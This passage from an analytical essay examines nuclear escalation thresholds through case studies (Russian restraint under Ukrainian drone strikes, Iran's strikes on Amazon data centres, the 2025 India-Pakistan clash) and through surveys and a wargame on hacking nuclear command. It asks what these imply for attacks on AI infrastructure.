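The source of the weapons may also matter. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones attack key Russian fertilizer plant linked to explosives production* notes that Ukraine typically uses domestically made drones for long-range strikes. This weakens any Russian claim that a nuclear power took part. The campaign was continuing at the end of November 2026, when drones struck two chemical plants in Togliatti, according to UA.News' *Drones from the Main Intelligence Directorate struck a Russian chemical plant* (2026).

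### How Russian officials have explained the restraint

As the attacks grew, Russian officials often described a higher threshold than the one in the doctrine, which no longer requires a threat to the state's existence. After a large raid reached Moscow in May 2026, a sympathetic television reporter told Peskov that Russians had more and more questions about such attacks. Peskov replied that nuclear deterrence made it impossible to threaten the existence of a nuclear-armed state, according to the Ukrainian site Comments Ukraine (2026). His answer implied that bombing the capital had not threatened Russia's existence.

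In his November article, Medvedev came close to admitting that the listed conditions are not enough by themselves to trigger nuclear use. He wrote that they had been met but that Russia did not yet need to use nuclear weapons.

Putin's warnings seem to depend on who is attacking. In October 2026 he threatened to use all available weapons if anyone attacked Kaliningrad or other Russian territory, according to UNN's *The Kremlin has once again started talking about nuclear weapons* (2026). Ukraine was already attacking Russian territory outside Kaliningrad, so he presumably meant NATO. None of the conditions in Russia's doctrine on conventional attacks, missile launches or massive raids depends on who is attacking. The attacker's identity matters for AI infrastructure because a government trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence would probably be American or Chinese.

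Russia did not use nuclear weapons after an alleged attack on one of Putin's residences. It claimed that Ukraine tried to hit the residence with drones in late December 2025, although the CIA concluded that the residence was not the target, according to Mediafax's *Emisarul american Jared Kushner a spus că Putin a asigurat SUA*. Jared Kushner, an American negotiator, thinks the episode made Putin draw back from a peace deal. In January 2026, Russia fired another Oreshnik missile at western Ukraine, again without a nuclear warhead, and called the strike retaliation.

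Kushner also said in November 2026 that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" in Ukraine, as Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine* (2026) reports. This is weak evidence about Russian policy because Kushner was describing a private conversation and had an interest in presenting the talks as a success, and because the assurance concerned only one war. But the assurance fits what Russia has done.

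### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states the next day, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by exploding nearby. Amazon reported structural damage and a loss of power to its equipment, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

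The attack had a larger effect than the number of buildings hit suggests. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently so that customers can keep working if one zone goes down. The drones took two of the three zones in its Emirati region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The outages affected banks, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software.

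Some of the lost computing may have served the military. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but they did not disclose whether the strikes affected their operations. Iran confirmed that it had meant to hit Amazon's facilities. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, the Modern War Institute reports. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also published a list naming dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American firms, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026).

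The 2018 American wording covers attacks on partners' infrastructure, but only "significant" ones, and damage to a few buildings in a war that already involved thousands of strikes hardly qualified. The United States continued its conventional campaign against Iran. Natalie Balents, a former State Department official, describes an American policy of expanding and dispersing military computing, exporting AI technology to allies and financing power grids abroad. None of these efforts involves nuclear weapons, and she thinks they are badly coordinated.

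The United States did not use nuclear weapons in response to the loss of its partners' data centres, even though Iran had none with which to retaliate. The president could also have argued that the American promise to non-nuclear states did not protect Iran. A nuclear response would be even less likely if Russia or China caused the same damage, because either could retaliate against American cities.

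In other ways the case is uninformative. The United States had far stronger conventional forces than Iran and was already using them, so it had no military need for a nuclear weapon. The strikes also did not force a separate decision about how to respond to an attack on AI infrastructure, because they were part of a barrage against many kinds of target. An attack on the same buildings in peacetime, or the loss of most American computing capacity abroad, would have forced such a decision.

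The case should worry the owners of data centres more than people who study nuclear thresholds. American nuclear and conventional power did not stop Iran from hitting the first sites or threatening others. But Iran had just lost its leader and was already under bombardment, so it had little left to fear from the United States. A government at peace would have a very strong reason not to bomb Virginia, so Balents goes too far in arguing that adversaries who strike data centres abroad have no reason to stop at America's borders.

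### Missiles between two nuclear powers

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 differs from the other cases because both sides had nuclear weapons. In April, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended the treaty on sharing the rivers of the Indus basin. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop its water as an act of war. The 2002 account of Pakistan's nuclear thresholds gave stopping the Indus as one of its two examples of "economic strangling". But India lacked the dams to hold back most of the water, so the suspension came closer to meeting the wording of that threshold than to causing the harm it describes.

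India began firing missiles at targets in Pakistan on 7 May. On 10 May it struck several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Pakistani military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had met. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

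A nuclear-armed country can therefore bomb another without an immediate nuclear response, even near a sensitive site. But the fighting lasted only four days, and neither side suffered a loss that threatened its survival. The hint of a nuclear meeting may have helped end the fighting by giving the United States a reason to press both governments to stop. If so, Pakistan's nuclear threshold affected the conflict even though nobody crossed it.

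### Surveys and a wargame

In a survey experiment for *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to American respondents. They varied whether the attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, but kept the effects comparable. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack.

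This finding fits poorly with the American wording on strategic attacks, which does not single out any weapon. If officials react as the public did, sabotage that ruined a data centre would be much less likely to lead to war than a missile that did the same damage.

Two other surveys are consistent with these findings. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey in which researchers asked 800 people recruited online how to respond in a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose to escalate with offensive action. Lauren Sukin, of Nuffield College, Oxford, studied which weapons Americans would be willing to see used. Expected civilian deaths had the strongest effect on their answers, but the type of weapon still mattered when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Cyberattacks were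 the most popular choice. Her survey was about using weapons, not responding to an attack, so it supports Kreps and Schneider only indirectly.

The wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) was closer to how real leaders decide than surveys are, because leaders argue with advisers and surveys ask individuals for a quick opinion. It took about three hours and was played by 580 people in 115 teams at eleven locations, including military colleges and universities in several countries. Most players were senior professionals, and 71% were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

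The researchers randomly gave some teams a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command and control system and temporarily stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. They also randomly told some teams that the enemy could do the same to them.

| | Can hack the enemy | Both sides can hack | Enemy can hack them | Neither side can hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
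| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

None of the teams whose only difference was that they were vulnerable fired first, although many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost the ability to fire. Several players said they were more cautious because they doubted their weapons would work. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had a way to hack the enemy, an advantage that also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included hacking the command system.

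The vulnerable teams did take other risks. Some gave junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to make launch automatic. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, and told the enemy so. That order resembles North Korea's law on automatic retaliation. If a government secretly adopted such an order, someone could unknowingly start a nuclear war by attacking a data centre that happened to serve nuclear command.

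For attacks on AI infrastructure, I find the results on overconfidence more troubling than those on fear. Advocates of sabotage worry that a country with superintelligence could disarm its rivals. The teams that became more aggressive were those that thought they could disarm an enemy. A government might therefore become more dangerous because it believed its own AI would let it do so, whether or not anyone had bombed its data centres.

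The results have several limitations. Only about 9% of teams, or no more than about ten, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the differences between groups depend on a few decisions. Teams did not face a live opponent. Schneider and colleagues also made the hacking tool unrealistically powerful. The vulnerable teams knew only that the enemy could attack their command system, and did not have to decide what to do after it had failed. The scenarios involved disputed territory, so they cannot show how players would react to the loss of their country's AI industry.

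### Bluff, or attacks that fell short?

Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) define a threshold by its strength and its location. Someone who calls Russia's triggers a bluff thinks the threshold is weak, so Moscow would probably not use nuclear weapons even after a far worse attack. Someone who says Ukraine's attacks fell short of the threshold thinks it is real but higher. Both would have predicted that Russia would not answer a refinery fire with a nuclear weapon, so its restraint does little to show which of them is right.

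It does count heavily against a third view, that an attack is likely to bring a nuclear response once it meets the conditions in paragraph 19. Several attacks arguably met them, and the drone raids did so repeatedly, but none brought a nuclear response. The conditions are therefore a poor guide to what a Russian president would do after a strike on data centres.

The argument that Russia is bluffing rests on how often and how vaguely it has made nuclear threats. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, concludes that years of intense Ukrainian strikes inside Russia have not increased the likelihood of nuclear use, according to the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel (2026). Like PISM, the institute treats the threats mainly as pressure on Western governments. This is convincing about the war in Ukraine, but it does not show that Russia would be equally restrained if the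 United States bombed it.

Russia also had particular reasons for restraint. In November 2024 PISM noted that Russia had the upper hand on the battlefield, hoped for a favourable deal under Trump and risked an American military response if it used a nuclear weapon. A government in that position has little to gain from nuclear use, however seriously it takes its doctrine. It might decide differently if it were losing or expected to be powerless within a year.

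Russia's nuclear threats may also have deterred some attacks. Mark Schneider cites a former American ambassador to NATO who concluded that the threats had intimidated Washington. The United States did not let Ukraine fire ATACMS deep into Russia until late in the war's third year, and NATO has never attacked Russia itself. If fear of nuclear war prevented the most dangerous attacks, the ones that happened are mostly those that someone had already judged fairly safe. Studying only those attacks would make the threshold look higher or weaker than it is.

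The number of cases is also very small. If each of the five kinds of attack in the table had independently carried a 45% chance of a nuclear response, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing no response at all (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Nobody seriously believes the risk was that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from judgements about Russian interests, not from the number of cases. Hundreds of drone raids provide little more evidence than a single raid would, because they are so alike.

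Older wars fit the same pattern. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, Britain retook them without using nuclear weapons. But the attackers in these cases, Argentina, Ukraine and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country has bombed the Russian, Chinese or American homeland, so nobody has seen how any of these governments would behave while waiting to learn whether more missiles were coming.

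None of the attacks has destroyed anything that the victim's leaders believed would decide their country's future. Refineries can reopen and rubber plants can be rebuilt, but leaders who believed their country was close to superintelligence might think its data centres could not be replaced in time. The restraint since 2024 is good evidence of how states respond to attacks on a few commercial buildings, but much weaker evidence of how those leaders would respond.
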